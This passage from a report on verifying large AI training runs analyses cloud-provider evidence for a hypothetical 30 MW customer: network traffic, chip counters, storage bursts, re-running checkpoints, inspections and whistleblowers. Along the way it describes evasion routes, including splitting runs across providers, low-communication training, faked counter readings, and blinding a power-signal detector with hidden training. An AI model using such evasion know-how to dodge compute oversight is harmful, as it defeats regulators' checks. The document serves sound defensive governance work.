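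Heim and colleagues argue that splitting a training run among providers is harder than it sounds, because a new generation of models typically needs about ten times the computation of the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. This is a good argument about runs far above the threshold, but a developer could split a run only slightly above it between two providers.

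### Traffic between machines

Large training runs usually use many copies of the model at once, and the copies have to combine their corrections for every parameter before each update. Separate copies in an inference service don't have any comparable data to exchange.

The difference in traffic is enormous. Take a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama, and suppose that each copy occupies 128 chips:

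1. At two bytes per correction, one full set of corrections is 810 gigabytes.
2. With the usual method of combining them, each copy sends about twice that, or 1.6 terabytes, in every cycle.
3. If a cycle takes six seconds, each copy sends about 270 gigabytes a second.

If the same 128 chips generated text instead, even at 100,000 tokens a second and four bytes per token, they would send only 0.4 megabytes a second, nearly 700,000 times less.

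A provider can observe this traffic without the customer's help. Heim and colleagues point out that even when a customer controls all the software on its servers, the provider still controls the network. The provider can record how much data each server sends, where it goes and when, without reading the contents. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues in interviews that they and others often collect measurements of this general kind to improve their services. In colocation, however, the tenant may own the network equipment as well as the servers.

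Network traffic would rule out most of the innocent explanations for the 30 MW. Unlike a large training run, chatbots, batch inference and cryptocurrency mining don't need thousands of servers to exchange results every few seconds. The traffic also shows which chips are working together, so it can distinguish one large run from ten smaller ones. Power smoothing doesn't hide this traffic. Meta's filler computation removed the pulses from its power draw, but the chips still had to exchange their corrections.

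Scientific simulation is harder to rule out. In an airflow simulation, for example, each chip may handle one region of space and must exchange results with other chips at every time step. Much of that traffic goes between neighbouring regions, whereas training combines results from every copy of the model. However, some simulations also exchange data among all their chips.

Running a trained model can also produce heavy network traffic. Chips that share one copy of a large model constantly pass results to each other, and a service that reads prompts on one group of servers and generates text on another has to send data between them. The provider therefore has to look at the pattern of traffic as well as the volume. Heim and colleagues didn't measure how often a detector would classify that pattern correctly.

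Training methods that communicate less would weaken the evidence. Suppose the copies in the earlier example combined their results only every 500 cycles, or about once every 50 minutes. Average traffic would fall from 270 gigabytes a second to 0.54. Shrinking each correction from 16 bits to 4 would reduce it to about 0.14. That is still more than 300 times the traffic of text generation, but it could be mistaken for a backup or a transfer of training data.

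In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose limiting network traffic instead of only monitoring it. A data centre would group its chips into pods of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. The pods could serve text to users but couldn't usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without anyone having to see any code.

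The same limits could interfere with services that generate images or video, which send far more data than text services do. Scher and Thiergart also warn that better methods for distributed training could make the limits ineffective. Stricter limits would help, but they would also disrupt more legitimate work.

### Counters on the chips

A power meter gives a rough idea of how hard a chip is working, but counters on the chip can measure this much more accurately. According to Ansari, an H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over its links to other chips. With a count of operations, the provider wouldn't have to guess the utilisation, which is the biggest unknown in the 30 MW estimate once the provider knows what chips the customer has. The count would still include filler and recomputation, since both are real arithmetic.

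Some chips can also count operations separately for each number format. Heim and colleagues say these counts would distinguish AI from most scientific computing, which tends to use higher-precision numbers. This is useful because simulation is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out from network traffic.

Memory use is limited evidence of training because memory can also be full during inference. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the parameter, its gradient and two running averages, while inference in 16-bit arithmetic needs only two bytes per parameter. But inference software often reserves most of the remaining memory for the requests it is handling.

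The most direct evidence would be a change in the model's parameters, because training changes them and inference doesn't. Heim and colleagues list such changes among the things a provider can't currently observe.

The bigger problem is that a customer that controls the operating system can report whatever numbers it likes. Ansari considers existing counters the weakest of three designs for measuring computation when the operator is dishonest, because they are meant for debugging and the chip's firmware can access them.

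One remedy is for the chip to sign each reading with a secret key stored in its hardware, so that software can't alter the reading unnoticed. This works only if nobody can extract the key or change the chip's firmware. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough. They cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in such features from Intel and AMD, and note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. If the flaw is in the hardware, the only fix may be to replace the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

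Ansari estimates that new chips with secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough to be useful.

Unprotected counters are still useful when a customer wants to show that it isn't training a frontier model, because the provider can compare them with its own power readings. If the counters show idle chips while the racks draw nearly full power, either the counters are wrong or something else in the racks is using the electricity. This check would miss a false report that matches the total power but misstates the kind of work the chips are doing.

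### Saved copies of the model

A copy that can restart a training run is bigger than the finished model. With the training method just described, it includes a high-precision version of each parameter and two running averages, or about 12 bytes per parameter. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that is 4.9 terabytes. If the run saves a copy every half hour, the storage system receives that much data in a burst 48 times a day. An inference server mostly reads from storage, loading a smaller copy of about 0.8 terabytes when it starts, and doesn't need to write the parameters back.

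Regular bursts of data written to storage would help to rule out inference, because training runs periodically save their progress so that they can resume after a failure. Dividing the size of each burst in bytes by 12 would give a rough idea of the number of parameters. The bursts wouldn't rule out simulation, because long simulations save their progress for the same reason.

If the customer uses the provider's storage service, the provider can see the size and timing of these files even when they are encrypted. The customer can avoid this by saving to disks inside its rented servers. Storage traffic is a plausible clue, but its error rate is not yet known. None of the three laboratory studies of training detection measured it, and Heim and colleagues leave it out of their table of signals a provider might observe.

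### Declarations and re-running the work

A provider can also ask a customer what it is using the cluster for and check the answer. Heim and colleagues suggest building this into the rental process. The provider would first record how known jobs behave on each kind of large cluster it offers. It would then verify each large customer's identity, ask about the intended use, and compare the answer with automatic measurements. If the measurements were unclear, someone would investigate.

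Some claims about what a customer is running are easy to check. For example, a customer that says it is mining cryptocurrency can produce the solutions its machines found, and anyone can verify that finding them took roughly the claimed amount of work.

A training run is harder to check, but it leaves a trail of saved copies. A checker can use them as follows:

1. The customer keeps its saved copies, along with the training data, settings and random choices that led from each copy to the next.
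2. The checker picks some of the intervals between copies at random.
3. It loads the copy from the start of each chosen interval and repeats the training.
4. It compares the result with the copy from the end of the interval.

The checker can detect a large lie by repeating a small random sample of the customer's work. If 5% of the intervals are false and the checker repeats 60 of them, it has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false interval. If the 30 MW customer divides its 90 days into 10,000 intervals of 13 minutes, repeating 60 of them takes about 370,000 chip-hours, or 15 days on 1,000 H100s. This is only 0.6% of the original work, but it is still a lot of computing for an audit.

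A checker who repeats the training computation may not get exactly the same results, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The checker has to allow for small differences, which a cheat might exploit. Baker and colleagues note that someone might be able to fake a convincing record of training that never took place, so the checker needs further tests to catch fakes.

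A successful check also does not show that the customer did nothing else. To show that, the checker has to add up all the declared work and see whether it accounts for the computation the machines could have done. Power draw is useful here because re-running the declared work also reduces the amount of hidden computation that could be consistent with an energy reading.

Re-running is the most intrusive check in this section because the checker needs the model, the code and the data, which may be worth more to the customer than the rented chips cost. Scher and Thiergart propose doing the work in a data centre that both sides trust and reporting only whether the records matched. Checking an inference service this way could require handing over some of its users' conversations.

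A less intrusive check is to compare the chips' electrical signals with recordings of the declared work, as Kimpson did on a single chip. But the customer controls the chips while the checker makes those recordings, and could secretly train a model at the same time. When Kimpson tested this, adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold was enough to make the detector miss a training run hidden alongside inference. The detector raised no extra alarms on declared work, so nothing appeared to be wrong.

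The checker therefore has to witness the recording. Kimpson also recommends occasionally running known training to see whether the detector still flags it. That training has to closely resemble the hidden work, because the blinded detector still flagged over 99% of ordinary training.

### Inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers

An inspector can count chips, trace cables and check which machines a power meter covers. A cloud provider can do most of this itself because it owns the equipment. Inspection adds more in colocation facilities and in data centres that AI developers own. In the latter, the company under suspicion also keeps the rental records and meter readings. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator for developers with their own data centres.

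Inspectors who can read the code have little need for a classifier. Scher and Thiergart argue more generally that access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready yet. But the code is what the customer most wants to protect, and inspectors can't be sure that the code they see is what normally runs.

People can also provide information that no instrument can. An engineer may know that the company started its training run with another provider, or that it is training the model for someone else. This kind of evidence is the most needed to support the claim that a particular customer is training a frontier model.

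Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews relatively simple to set up, but say their effectiveness is unclear. Whistleblower programmes depend on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well staff can lie. A resentful former employee might also make a false accusation. A provider could check the accusation against its records, but it has no power to question its customer's staff, so most of this evidence is available only to regulators.

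### Combining the checks

Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both combine these checks into larger systems for verifying agreements between states, but they do it differently.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to copy a sample of the network traffic and the other to measure physical signals such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence agencies. Once fully developed, each layer should be able to verify compliance by itself, so anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. Because it has to work by itself, the layer that uses power meters also includes re-running some of the declared work.

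Scher and Thiergart start with all the chips that could contribute to a forbidden run and remove those that are too few or too slow. They then subtract the chip-hours that some check has shown to be harmless, until too few remain for the run. The 30 MW customer has about 62 million chip-hours in 90 days. A run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million at 40% utilisation, so the customer would have to account for nearly 90% of its chip-hours to show that it hadn't done such a run.

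The time estimates in the table come from Scher and Thiergart's November 2024 report, and the obstacles come from Baker and colleagues' July 2025 paper. The two sources also disagree somewhat about what is ready to use.

| Check | Scher and Thiergart's estimate | What Baker and colleagues say |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Under a year, high feasibility | Little preparation needed, but effectiveness unclear |
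| Network | Under a year for traffic limits, high feasibility | Devices that copy traffic still need suitable hardware and methods of analysis |
| Power and similar signals | Under two years with temporary access to code, high feasibility | Needs sensors, better predictions of normal power draw and tamper-proof enclosures |
| Re-running declared work | One to five years, medium feasibility | Needs trusted clusters and tests for faked records |
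| Security processors attached to chips, or security features inside them | Two to five years for attached processors, medium feasibility | Features inside current chips are probably not secure enough |

Scher and Thiergart disagree with Baker and colleagues partly because they chose different methods. Limiting traffic between pods is much easier than copying and interpreting it. They also seem to mean different things by readiness. Scher and Thiergart estimate how long a method would take to develop, while Baker and colleagues stress that a determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems.

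Kimpson's experiment gives some support to the estimate for power signals. The method worked within about two years of the report, but only on a single chip.

An ordinary provider doesn't need most of these measures because it already has the rental records and the network, and it isn't trying to catch a government. Its limitation is legal rather than technical, because it can't demand to see a customer's model.

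### Objections to wider monitoring

The most serious objection is confidentiality. Even without seeing any code or data, a provider could infer from network and storage records how big a company's next model is and when it might be ready. A provider that also develops AI would be collecting this information about its competitors.

Governments might also want the records for other purposes, which gives foreign customers reason to worry about what a provider stores. Heim and colleagues point to a Chinese law that requires companies to assist the intelligence services, and to US surveillance orders in 2022 that gave the government access to more than 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

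Heim and colleagues reply that the provider could keep the details to itself and notify the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Customers might also use secure hardware to prove one fact about a job without revealing the rest. The first approach limits routine reporting but doesn't stop a government from demanding existing records. The second depends on hardware that Baker and colleagues don't yet trust. Keeping only totals and deleting them after a fixed period would be a more dependable protection, though it would leave less evidence for later investigations.

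Another objection is cost, since large cloud companies can afford compliance departments but new duties could make it harder for small ones to compete. The proposed US rule on identity checks would have covered all foreign customers, and a presidential advisory committee on telecommunications was among its critics. According to Heim and colleagues, critics doubted whether the rule would stop cyberattacks and worried about privacy and the competitiveness of American providers.

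According to the paper, its proposal covers only customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. This is a good reply as long as the threshold stays there. A provider examining 20 large customers is very different from the Sacramento utility searching every customer's records. But as chips improve, a fixed threshold on computation will gradually cover more ordinary companies unless regulators raise it.

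Strict monitoring in one country may also drive customers to another. Heim and colleagues accept this and call for international standards, which would need the cooperation of countries that might profit from looser rules. They don't have a solution for the period before such standards exist.

Baker and colleagues warn of a different danger, that devices for checking compliance could become tools for spying or sabotage. Both sides would need to examine the design of any network tap and limit what it can transmit. The researchers are especially cautious about chips that refuse to run unapproved work, and suggest requiring several parties to agree before anyone can shut a machine down.

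These objections apply much more strongly to some checks than to others. Looking at rental records barely intrudes on the customer's privacy, looking at network totals intrudes a little, and re-running the work intrudes a great deal. A provider can start with the least intrusive check and stop once it has an answer.

### The 30 MW customer with more evidence

The table shows how far each kind of evidence supports the four claims.

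| Evidence | Machines were running | Size of the computation | Work was training | This customer trained a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rental records | No | Upper limit | Weak hint | Name on the contract |
| Customer identity | No | No | Weak hint from line of business | Who is behind the contract |
| Pooled records | No | Upper limit across providers | No | Whether a run could span providers |
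| Network traffic | Yes, if servers work together | Number of chips in one job and its length | Strong, except against some simulations | No |
| Chip counters, if genuine | Yes | Good count, including filler | Moderate | No |
| Storage traffic | Partly | Rough number of parameters | Moderate, untested | May link two sites |
| Declaration with re-running | Yes, for declared work | Yes, for declared work | Yes | Mostly, but capability needs a separate test |
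| Site inspection | Yes, during the visit | Upper limit from chip count | Yes, with access to code | Partly |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Yes, if truthful | Roughly | Yes, if truthful | Yes, if truthful |

Suppose the provider first checks its rental records, which list 28,600 H100s on one fast network, reserved for the full 90 days. An identity check then shows that the customer develops language models and doesn't resell computing. The estimate is still 0.66 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but it no longer depends on guesses about the chips. A reseller's clients and a physics laboratory are now unlikely explanations. The customer could still be running a chatbot or training a dozen smaller models.

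The network data narrows this down. For 80 of the 90 days, 24,000 of the chips exchanged large amounts of data with each other about every six seconds. The other 4,600 communicated mainly with the internet, so they were probably serving users. At 30 to 50% utilisation, the 24,000 chips could have performed 0.49 to 0.82 × 10^26 operations in those 80 days. Given the customer's business, this was almost certainly a single training run. Its total compute was several times above the European threshold and probably below the former American one.

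The provider then asks the customer, which declares that it trained a model with 250 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that would take 6 × 10^25 operations, which implies a utilisation of 37%. This is ordinary for a large run, so the declaration fits the other evidence. If the customer had declared only 10 trillion tokens, the implied utilisation would have been 9%, and the provider would have had good reason to ask what else the chips were doing.

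An independent checker could re-run part of the training to confirm the declaration. Even then, someone would have to test the finished model to find out whether it was among the most capable of its time.

Pooling providers' records could still change the answer. Suppose a second provider rented the same customer 24,000 H100s for the following 60 days. At the same utilisation, they could have added 4.5 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. Suppose also that, according to storage logs, a file of about 3 terabytes left the first site as its run ended and arrived at the second just before work began there. That is the right size for a saved copy of a model with 250 billion parameters, so the customer probably continued the same run. The combined run would pass 10^26 operations, although neither provider would find a run of that size in its own records.
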